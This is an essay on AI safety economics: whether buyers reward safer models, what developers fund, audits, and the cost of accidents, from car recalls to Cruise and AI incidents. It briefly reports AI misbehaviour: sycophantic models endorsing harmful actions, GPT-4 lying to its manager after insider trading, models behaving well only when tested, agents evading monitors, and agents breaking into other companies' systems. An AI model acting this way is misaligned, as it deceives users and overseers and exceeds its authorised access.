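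By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. This is OpenAI's own account, and its promises are not evidence that the changes worked.

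The commercial signals OpenAI had when it decided to release the model favoured the less safe version. Users' feedback after the release helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the model within days, which suggests that the market can help correct flattery at least when it is this crude. Milder flattery might have gone unnoticed.

Later experiments suggest that the problem is not limited to one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called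 the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. Yet participants consistently rated the flattering models as better and trusted them more, as PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports. In the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers warn that this preference could reward developers for making models sycophantic.

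Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who may never get an apology and is not the chatbot's customer in that conversation. This is an externality of a feature users like. However, the experiments measured opinions and intentions, not which chatbot people pay for over several years. Business customers may also want something different. A lawyer checking a contract with a model has good reason to want it to disagree, which fits Dario Amodei's distinction between business and consumer markets.

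### What companies choose to study

Published research gives a broader but rougher picture of what developers fund. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Four subjects accounted for 69 of them:

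- better ways of training on human feedback (31 papers)
- interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model (19)
- robustness, or how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs (10)
- safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities (9)

Delaney and colleagues also asked how research on each subject would benefit a company's reputation, its ability to satisfy regulators and the usefulness of its products. They expected three subjects to remain neglected without outside support. The first was the study of models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, because such work could alarm the public and help a claimant prove that the company knew of a danger. The second was harm that arises when several AI systems interact, because it may be unclear whose system caused it. The third was entirely new kinds of AI that would be safe by design, because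 this research could take many years to produce anything useful.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a different gap in a wider set of papers. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, false statements, and medical or financial uses. Six company papers covered effects on users' behaviour, but none examined addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, which had already led to lawsuits.

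Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief in extreme risks that leads researchers to study the model itself instead of how people use it. The overall figures are weak evidence for the commercial explanation. Universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas, though they have no chatbot sales to protect. They may lack the data, since companies rarely share records of how people use their products. Companies also devoted 16% of their research to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at universities.

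Universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies did, but the gap varied by subject. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the companies published 24 papers and the universities 28. On misinformation, which includes spam and phishing, the companies published 8 and the universities 53. Customers want accurate answers for themselves, whereas the people who receive phishing messages mostly have no relationship with the developer. This is the pattern one would expect if companies studied what their customers pay for, though the numbers are small and depend on keywords in titles and abstracts.

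Papers are also a poor measure of spending. Companies may withhold research that would help competitors or attackers, and much routine safety work is never published. Sorting papers by subject also requires judgment. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, a post about the survey by Delaney and colleagues, looked up the field he knew and assumed that all the data was "fairly noisy". Neither survey covers the period since March 2025, in which companies have given AI agents much more to do.

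### Who would pay for each kind of work

The table draws mainly on the surveys and the InstructGPT study. The first two answer columns are judgments about who gains or loses money. The counts for accuracy and filters come from Strauss and colleagues, and the rest come from Delaney and colleagues.

| Kind of work | Who benefits most | Who has a commercial reason to pay | Evidence of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
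| Following instructions | Buyers | Buyers | InstructGPT; 31 papers on human feedback |
| Fewer false statements | Buyers and people who rely on them | Buyers | InstructGPT; 24 company papers on accuracy |
| Resistance to injected instructions | Deployers and their customers | Deployers | 10 papers on robustness in general |
| Security of model weights | Developers and possible victims of a thief | Developers | Neither survey measures it |
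| Misuse filters | Third parties | Developers, to protect their reputation | In wide use; 4 papers in all |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The public | Developers, in part | 9 papers on safety evaluations; government institutes |
| Detection of deception | Buyers and the public | Buyers, if the deception costs them money | 3 papers on honesty |
| Interpretability | Developers and, later, the public | Developers, indirectly | 19 papers, mostly by Anthropic |
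| Preparation for loss of control | Everyone | Some deployers | 3 papers on power-seeking, none on control |

Commercial value and the prevention of serious harm probably overlap most in defences against injected instructions. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads it may obey the attacker instead of its user. A travel agency whose chatbot could leak passport numbers this way has a strong reason to pay for a defence, which also protects its customers. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more work on robustness than they publish, because published defences can help attackers. They also expect robustness to pay well, since it lets companies use AI where mistakes are expensive.

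Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for it and can try to remove its safeguards. The developer has a commercial reason to protect the weights, because a stolen copy would take away business. But that loss may be far smaller than the damage a criminal or a hostile government could do with the model. A developer that considered only its own loss would guard the weights well against competitors, but perhaps not well enough against a determined state.

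Misuse filters, which block harmful requests or answers, are harder to sell. Honest customers gain little from them and are worse off when a filter refuses a harmless question, while dishonest customers would pay to avoid them. Yet companies use filters widely. Strauss and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on people misusing Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns, so Anthropic was evidently paying someone to look for misuse. But the filters in a developer's own chatbot may be missing when a deployer builds on the same model, and little published research shows how well deployers replace them.

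Existing law sometimes creates a commercial reason for safety work. Research on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, became popular partly because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. Researchers have since used a similar approach to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which this approach reduced a model's score on dangerous questions nearly to the level of guessing, with little loss of other abilities.

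Few customers would pay extra for a test of whether a model can help design a weapon. The developer may still pay for one, because passing helps it claim that the model is safe, and because the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of some models. But neither reason gives the developer an incentive to make the test difficult. Delaney and colleagues warn that developers may design tests that are too easy, and that outside testers who depend on developers for business may do the same. They recommend government and philanthropic funding for evaluations regardless of how much companies spend.

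Customers have more reason to pay to detect deception aimed at them than deception aimed at a model's developer. In one experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulated company. It traded on inside information and then gave its manager a false explanation. A real company would pay to catch this because it could be fined. It would have less reason to pay for research into whether a model behaves well only while its developer is testing it, at least until such a model had caused it a loss.

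Commercial incentives do not explain interpretability research very well. Most customers never see the results, though the research may help a developer hire scientists, satisfy rules that require explanations and eventually build better models. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the number of interpretability papers may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all companies share. If so, Anthropic spent a good deal on safety research that its customers were not paying for. This is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that a company's spending on safety does not prove that it had a commercial reason to do so.

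Preparing for loss of control includes studying whether models seek power and finding ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Researchers call the latter control, and one example is having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger model's code for hidden back doors. Some of this work could make products less valuable. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and restricting those tendencies to prevent power-seeking might make it worse at the job.

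The commercial case for control has probably improved since 2024, because agents can now do expensive damage. An employer might buy a monitoring tool such as Apollo Research's Watcher to protect its files. The tool could also catch an agent trying to escape supervision, though a far more capable system might be able to evade it.

### Whether outside work changes anything

A charity may achieve very little by funding safety work that developers would pay for anyway. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, this became the basis of an argument about where donors should give. Developers spend on safety until spending more no longer benefits them, so they can spend less if someone else does part of the work. The break-in gave them stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, so a larger share of outside work may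 now replace work they would have done themselves. According to this argument, donors should prefer ambitious alignment research, ways to verify international treaties, and political campaigning.

The simple version of the Gordon-Loeb model supports this reasoning. In the earlier example, a company facing a $1 billion loss spends $21.6 million on safety, which leaves a 3.2% risk of an accident. If a charity pays for $10 million of the same precautions, the company's best response is to cut its own spending to $11.6 million, and the risk stays at 3.2%. If the charity pays for $30 million, the company spends nothing and the risk falls only to 2.5%. In Tsoy's model, deployers also cut back their own safety work when the developer does more.

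But research often makes precautions more effective instead of just adding to them. Suppose the charity discovers a method that makes every dollar of safety spending twice as effective. The company then cuts its spending to $17.4 million, but the risk falls to 2.2%.

| What the charity does | Company spends | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $21.6 million | 3.2% |
| Pays for $10 million of the same precautions | $11.6 million | 3.2% |
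| Pays for $30 million of the same precautions | Nothing | 2.5% |
| Finds a method that doubles the effect of each dollar | $17.4 million | 2.2% |

The argument is also weaker for research that rivals can copy, because a single developer may not find it worth funding. A donor who pays for such research adds to total spending on it. Outside research can lead companies to spend more too. Delaney and colleagues expected developers to take up control research if people outside the companies showed it was promising.

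Companies also do not always act in their own interest. A test for sycophancy would have saved OpenAI from an embarrassing withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, but its release process did not include one. If an outside group had offered a good test a few months earlier, it might have prevented the failure, even though OpenAI later did the same work itself. A developer's own test also does not fully replace an outside evaluation, because part of the value of an outside evaluation is its independence.

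Counting papers cannot show how often outside safety work replaces a developer's own. Better evidence would be a developer's budget showing that it had cut a safety programme after a charity or university began doing the same work. Without such evidence, the argument is a good reason not to fund ordinary product improvements, such as making a chatbot follow instructions slightly better, but a much weaker reason to avoid every subject that interests developers.

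The second part of the argument is that preventing small failures could reduce the pressure for stronger safeguards, because visible failures make developers, governments and the public more aware of danger. Wei Dai has a similar concern, that solving the problems leaders can see will make them release models too early. The GPT-4o case gives this argument some support, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but added it to its release tests only after the failure.

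However, small failures can hurt people, and governments may ignore them or respond badly. Developers also have strong financial reasons to keep building more capable models whether or not outsiders make those models safer. Even on this argument, preventing warnings does only slight harm, and good controls become very important once AI systems are capable of taking over. Nobody knows when that will be, and control methods take time to develop, so if donors hold back in the hope of more warnings, the controls may not be ready when they are needed.

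## Whether buyers can recognise a safer model

Customers can reward a developer for safety only if they can tell its models from less safe ones. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what may happen when they can't. The seller knows whether a car has hidden faults, but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and the price falls too.

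Something similar could happen with chatbots. Suppose travel agencies can rent one from a careful developer or a careless one. Each month, the careful developer's chatbot is worth $100 to an agency and costs $80 to supply. The careless developer's chatbot is worth $60, because the agency has to pay for its false promises, and costs $50 to supply. Agencies pay whatever they expect a chatbot to be worth.

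| What agencies know | Price | Careful developer's profit | Careless developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots are safe | $100 or $60 | $20 | $10 |
| Only that 50% are unsafe | $80 | $0 | $30 |
| Only that 60% are unsafe | $76 | −$4 | $26 |

In the last case, careful developers lose money on every customer and eventually leave the market. Agencies can then no longer buy the better product, though the chatbot they get is worth the $60 they pay.

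Akerlof treated the quality of each car as fixed, whereas developers choose how careful to be, which makes the problem worse. As long as agencies can't see the difference, a careful developer can gain $30 per customer by dropping its safety work, even if all its rivals are careful.

### What customers learn from using a model

Developers sell to the same customers month after month, so those customers learn how reliable a model is, whereas used-car buyers may never meet the seller again. Suppose one model gets the refund rules wrong in 1 conversation out of 100 and another in 1 out of 1,000. The chance that the worse model gets through 500 conversations without a mistake is less than 1%, so a customer that reads its transcripts will soon notice the errors.

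Suppose one model leaks a passport number once in a million conversations and another once in ten million. An agency with 10,000 conversations a month has about an 89% chance of seeing no leak in a year with the first model and a 99% chance with the second, so most agencies will be satisfied with either. An agency of that size would need about 25 years without a leak to be 95% confident that a model's rate was below one in a million.

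A thousand agencies that pooled their records could tell the two models apart within a few months, but an agency that reports a leak also reveals it to its own customers. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, found that only around 8% reported AI-related incidents. Most buyers seem to have had no accident to learn from, or none that they noticed.

Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge its quality by using it, and a credence good if they can't judge it even after using it. Everyday reliability is mostly an experience good. The absence of hidden deception is closer to a credence good, because users can't tell a model that successfully deceives them from an honest one.

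### An experiment with good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality. Each of 330 online participants made 30 judgments about whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and earned about ten cents for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones were mostly wrong. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

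Groups that saw only the systems' names chose bad systems about as often as if they had chosen at random. Although they found out after every decision whether it was correct, they learned little about how common bad systems were. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

Other groups also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. The scores did not lead people to use AI more often, but they helped them choose better systems. Over ten decisions, participants earned about 36 more coins when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

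A final group could identify the only good system among ten with certainty. They still let AI decide only 58% of the time and earned about a fifth less than they could have. Better information helps people avoid bad products, but they may still not buy a good one.

The experiment tests only part of the lemons argument. Prices were fixed, so it can't show whether buyers would pay a better seller more, and quality meant accuracy and good training data, not safety. Participants also saw a new set of systems after every decision, so they couldn't learn to trust a particular one. Real customers can, but they rarely get immediate and correct feedback on whether a model has behaved safely. A more direct test would be to offer companies two equally capable models with different safety records and prices, and measure how much extra they would pay for the safer one.

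### What businesses say

Surveys of businesses give very different impressions of how much safety matters to buyers, partly because their respondents and questions differ. McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. YouGov's *Business Sentiment Tracker* covers British businesses in general, while its *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK* covers small ones. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, asked in June 2026 what had prevented or delayed AI adoption. The North Carolina Department of Commerce looked at companies with no plans to use AI in the next six months.

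| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | AI specialists at about 500 organisations | Nearly two thirds cited security and risk as a barrier to expanding AI agents |
| YouGov | UK small businesses that use software | 65% cited reliability and accuracy, 51% data security and privacy |
| YouGov | UK businesses in general | 39% cited accuracy or reliability |
| North Carolina Department of Commerce | Businesses not planning to use AI | About 22% cited privacy or security, 63% had no use for AI |
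| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | 41% had met no barrier in the past three months |

Concern is highest among the specialists responsible for these issues. When the ONS asked about actual delays, the leading reasons included cost and a lack of expertise.

*AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the clearest evidence that businesses can worry about AI and still adopt it. Researchers telephoned 3,500 businesses in early 2025 and then interviewed 100 of them at greater length. Data security and accuracy were the most common challenges raised in the longer interviews, but most businesses said their concerns had not stopped or delayed them. One small retailer using AI said the technology "gets it wrong quite a lot of times" and causes trouble with refunds.

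One exception was a transport business that tried AI cameras meant to detect people and moving objects from its trucks, found them unreliable and did not install any more. This is how the market should work, but the buyer could see the fault in a trial. The interviews also took place when only 7% of the businesses using AI had agents. Companies may have become more cautious now that AI mistakes can include deleting files as well as producing bad text.

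A more recent survey for McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for that idea. It covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Companies that made the most money from AI were more likely both to use agents widely and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions and AI-driven attacks. We would expect this if dependence on agents made buyers care more about safety, but only 92 respondents were in that group. The question was also about reducing risks, not cancelling a purchase. The restraint that the survey did measure was financial, with about 20% saying that running costs had limited their use of AI.

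Concern also doesn't always lead to precautions. In McKinsey's earlier survey, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity, but for almost every kind of risk, fewer respondents were working to reduce it than were worried about it.

Even buyers who do hesitate to use AI may not reward careful developers. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who don't use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Someone who avoids AI altogether takes business from careful and careless developers alike. A worried buyer rewards safety only by choosing a safer model instead of no model, and most of these surveys measure only whether people hesitate.

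### How carefully buyers check

A buyer who cares about safety could test a model before paying for it. In the travel agency example, when half the chatbots are unsafe and all cost $80, finding a safe one is worth $20 a month, or $240 a year. If a thorough test costs $5,000, no single agency will pay for it. A hundred agencies could split the cost at $50 each, but, as with safety research that rivals can copy, each would rather let the others pay.

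Even buyers with more at stake often don't check the models they use. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites research showing that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models by 2023. Only 61% of those hospitals evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals have expert staff and records to test against, so a small travel agency is unlikely to do better. Some hospitals may have relied on tests by the supplier, which has the most reason to report good results.

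Businesses have several advantages over consumers. They can try a model on their own documents, keep records of its mistakes and negotiate a contract that makes the supplier pay for some of them. Consumers often get a chatbot free and may enjoy its faults, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments with flattering models showed.

But many small businesses buy AI much as consumers do. According to DSIT, 27% of the businesses using AI spent nothing on it in 2024. Among users and prospective users that could give a figure, the median was £2,000, which would not pay for much testing. One small business complained, "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not". Most businesses had a person check the AI's output, though few had a set procedure. Such checks can catch a wrong figure in a report, but they don't detect a model leaking data in the background.

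Some of the businesses relied on reputation instead, placing more trust in widely used systems or big brands. This is reasonable up to a point, because a famous developer has more to lose from a scandal. But a brand may be famous for its capabilities, price or owner, and buyers who choose a system because others use it add no new information about its safety.

### Safety grades and sales

Another way to test whether buyers choose safer models is to compare developers' sales with independent safety ratings. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known rating. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The July 2026 edition graded nine developers. The table gives each developer's overall grade and its grades in three of the six categories on which the overall grade is based.

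| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade alone could mislead a buyer. Meta ranks fourth overall, but it scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms, which probably matter most to an ordinary customer. The scores also cover a company's governance and openness, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

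If the three developers with the highest grades sold far more than the three with the lowest, that would be weak evidence that unsafe AI does not sell. The top three also make some of the most capable models and have a great deal of money, so customers could be choosing them for other reasons. Even Anthropic, which has the highest grade, owes much of its success with businesses to Claude's coding, as Kahn reported.

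Sales could also influence safety work, because a developer with large sales can afford more safety researchers. McKinsey's figures on responsible AI, its term for the practices that make AI trustworthy, have the same weakness. Organisations that invest at least $25 million in these practices are much more likely to report that AI contributes over 5% of their operating profit. McKinsey concludes that the investment is a "key enabler" of value. But a company that can spend $25 million on this is usually large, and may already have been profiting from AI.

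The lemons argument does not explain some purchases from developers with poor grades. Grok's antisemitic posts were already widely known when the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI, so the Pentagon could see the fault and evidently cared more about something else.

Demand for cheap open models is harder to interpret. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all release models that other companies can download and run, and none of the four has an overall grade above D-. These models should appeal to the fifth of respondents whose organisations limit their use of AI because of running costs. But a company that runs a model on its own computers also keeps its customers' data there, which can improve security, and it can add its own filters. Heavy use of open models would therefore show that buyers don't put the developer's grade first, but those buyers could still care about safety.

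Changes in safety ratings might eventually provide better evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If customers follow the ratings, some who consider the two companies' models equal in quality and price should have moved from xAI to Meta. Sales to all customers would be weaker evidence, because a new model or a price cut could easily explain a change in them.

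### System cards, audits and certificates

Developers can respond to the lemons argument by publishing evidence that their models are safe. Many release a new model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model, what went wrong and which safeguards they added. In theory, publishing this could solve the problem without regulation. The safest developer publishes its results to stand out, the next safest follows so that buyers don't mistake it for something worse, and eventually only the worst developer has a reason to stay silent.

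Erlei and colleagues note that this reasoning requires buyers to be able to verify the results and sellers to be able to publish them at no cost. In practice, sellers report favourable results, leave out others and may make the documents hard to follow. Publishing results also doesn't make a model safe, since a frank system card might describe a problem that nobody has solved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety.

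Experience in other industries suggests that simple, independent information can help buyers choose better products. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades for restaurants improved hygiene and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Published ratings in health care also influenced patients' choices, but they led some providers to select their patients to protect their scores. A developer could similarly protect its score by training a model to do well on whatever the rating measures.

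An outside auditor is more credible than the seller, but someone has to pay for the audit. If the developer pays, it can choose the auditor, limit what the auditor sees and perhaps withhold a bad report. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as Delaney and colleagues warned about outside testers. If buyers pay, each would rather wait for another buyer to do it. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigned the auditors and published every report. Careful developers should welcome this, but careless ones would have little reason to join unless customers or the law required it.

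The travel agency example shows roughly how strict an audit must be. Suppose half the chatbots are unsafe, every safe one passes the audit, and the audit costs nothing. Chatbots that fail it sell for $60.

| Unsafe chatbots that pass | Price of a certified chatbot | Careful developer's profit | Careless developer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $80 | $0 | $30 |
| One in three | $90 | $10 | $20 |
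| One in seven | $95 | $15 | $15 |
| None | $100 | $20 | $10 |

An audit that catches two thirds of unsafe chatbots is useful to buyers and keeps careful developers in business. But a developer still earns more on average by being careless and hoping to pass. Being careful earns more only if the audit catches more than six in seven unsafe chatbots.

Buyers also need to know what a certificate covers. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate covers the organisation's procedures and doesn't guarantee that a given model is safe. A certificate for one version of a model may mean little after an update. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, customers who had approved the earlier version were left using a different product. A deployer can also retrain a certified model or connect it to systems that the auditor never tested.

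Promises about a developer's future conduct are even less dependable. According to Axios, reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A customer who had chosen one of these companies partly for that commitment could have claimed a refund only if the commitment was in the contract.

Many of the businesses in the DSIT interviews wanted more guidance, such as a list of approved tools with a good reputation. For some dangers, buyers could learn much more from such a list than from their own experience. An agency would need 25 years to check from its own use that a model leaks a passport number less than once in a million conversations, whereas an auditor could run three million automated conversations and count the leaks. But this works only if the model behaves the same way during the audit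 as afterwards. If it can recognise a test, even three million more conversations may reveal nothing, and its place on the list would lead buyers to trust the kind of model they most need to avoid.

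## What accidents cost the developer

Buyers who can't judge a model in advance may still leave after an accident, and courts or regulators may impose damages or fines. The more of the harm a developer has to pay for, the stronger its reason to prevent accidents. AI companies publish little about what their accidents have cost them, so the best measurements come from older industries.

### Car recalls and share prices

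Economists often use an event study to estimate what an accident costs a company. They compare the company's share returns around the day of the bad news with its usual returns. The difference, called the abnormal return, measures how much shareholders lost because of the news. If investors are well informed, that loss reflects everything they expect the accident to cost the company, including lost sales and lawsuits, but it doesn't measure what the victims lost.

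*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars, including 116 major recalls by the three largest American car manufacturers. Shareholders lost far more than the recalls cost. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) put the loss for cars at nearly seven times the direct cost, and some later economists put it at twelve times. A penalty of seven times the direct cost would give a company reason to be careful even if only one defect in seven led to a recall.

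Other economists soon disputed the result. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined it in a paper with the same title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, and found much weaker evidence of losses. Marcus and Bromiley repeated the analysis with 119 major recalls by four manufacturers. Shares fell by 0.72% over two days but rebounded about a week later, which reduced the total loss to about 0.1% by the eighth trading day. Marcus and Bromiley therefore doubted that the market would deter anyone. However, their daily figures show that the shares then slipped again and were about 0.5% down after ten days. Ordinary price movements over that period are about as large, so the data don't show whether there was a small lasting loss.

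Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, kept only the 91 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the previous year. The two-day loss was 0.64%, followed by a gain of 1.11% on the sixth and seventh days. When they analyzed companies and periods separately, the only statistically significant losses were at Ford and Chrysler in 1977 and 1978, when the regulator enforced recalls vigorously and Chrysler was at risk of bankruptcy.

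An average across 91 recalls can reveal a penalty that a manager would have had trouble seeing in their own company's share price. The price rose in about 40% of the recalls, and in 64% the newspaper carried other news about the company on the same day.

Losses in other industries are also modest as a share of company value. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* reports that company value fell by an average of 0.63% within five days of a recall, or 1.15% if the meat was a health hazard. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found a larger average loss of 2.1% within two days across 66 data breaches. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues, 2003) covered 43 breaches and found a clear loss only when the attackers had reached confidential data. *Is There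 a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a fall of about 0.6% that lost statistical significance within days.

A small percentage loss at a large company is still a lot of money, and Equifax's breach cost it well over $1 billion. But these studies give little reason to think that the penalty rises in proportion to the harm.

### When a dangerous car was profitable

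Bromiley and Marcus also studied the finances of a single defect, the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. A federal investigation in 1978 found 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. Ford had rushed the car to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. The table gives Bromiley and Marcus's estimates of what a company would gain and lose by selling 1.5 million such cars.

| Millions of 1981 dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
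|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the tank | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| Profit from selling sooner | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Cost of lawsuits | 23.6 | 33.6 |
| Net gain if there is no recall | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| Cost of a recall | 33.8 | 150.8 |

The lawsuits cost roughly $460,000 to $660,000 for each person killed or seriously injured, and the company would still have saved more than it paid. Bromiley and Marcus conclude that lawsuits alone would not have been an adequate deterrent. The margin is thin, though. With the lowest savings and the highest legal bill, the company would have lost $4.7 million.

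If *I* is the company's net gain from selling the defective car without a recall, *C* the cost of a recall and *p* its probability, the company's expected gain is *I* − *pC*. Selling the car is therefore profitable on average as long as *p* is less than *I*/*C*, which is between about 4% and 62%, depending on the estimates used.

Most of this uncertainty is about how customers would react to a recall. The low estimate assumes that a recall costs the company $1 million in lost sales, and the high one assumes $98 million in lost sales and incentives for dealers. A manufacturer whose customers would keep buying after a recall therefore has less financial reason to avoid the risk of a defect than one that would lose many sales.

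About 40% of the gross gain came from selling the car sooner. An AI developer that cuts its safety tests short makes a similar gain, which may be larger if the first company to release a new capability wins most of the customers.

### Cruise's robotaxis

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Before the end of the month, California had withdrawn Cruise's permit and regulators were accusing the company of withholding details, Fortune (2024) reported. Almost all of Cruise's executives left. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service after spending more than $10 billion on it (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*).

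The direct penalties were small. The federal road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the company agreed to pay another $500,000 after admitting that it had given the regulator a false record. GM also paid the injured woman a settlement that CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* calls "substantial" without giving a figure. Together, the two fines were less than 0.1% of the $3.48 billion that Cruise lost in 2023.

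The indirect costs were much larger, but it's hard to say how many of them the accident caused. GM said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the service, and growing competition. That explanation is believable given Cruise's finances. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts its operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that GM invested another $850 million eight months after the accident, which it would hardly have done if the accident had already convinced it to give up on Cruise. Ford and Volkswagen also abandoned their robotaxi plans.

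ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM had planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, but cut its spending on Cruise after the accident. Cruise spent more than a year rebuilding while its rival Waymo opened in new cities. The accident probably hastened Cruise's closure, which might have happened anyway.

Even a small share of the cost of closing the service would exceed the fines. General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) records $0.5 billion in charges for ending the service. If a fifth of that was due to the accident, the accident cost GM $100 million, or 50 times the fines. The company's loss may well have exceeded the harm to the one person injured, the opposite of what we would expect from the theory of externalities.

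The Cruise case is a limited guide to what accidents cost other AI developers. Cruise needed a permit to operate, so a regulator could stop its revenue at once, whereas most developers can keep selling a chatbot after an accident. Cruise also misled its regulators, and nobody can say how much it would have lost if it had been honest with them.

GM's shares rose at first when it announced it was closing the business, and ended the week flat, according to InsideEVs. Investors apparently welcomed an end to the losses, so the share price that day doesn't measure what the accident had cost.

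### What AI developers have lost so far

AI developers have now had several serious accidents of their own. The table covers the best-known cases.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Known cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against Character.AI over teenagers' deaths and self-harm, from 2024 | Young users and their families | Undisclosed settlements; loss of most teenage use |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI over the deaths of ChatGPT users, from 2025 | Users and their families | Legal costs of unknown size; new parental controls |
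| Sexualised images made by xAI's Grok, winter of 2025–26 | The people in the pictures | Temporary bans in three countries; investigations; limits on the feature |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Delayed training; a Senate inquiry |
| Access to a Medicare portal by OpenAI's agents | The US government | Further delay |
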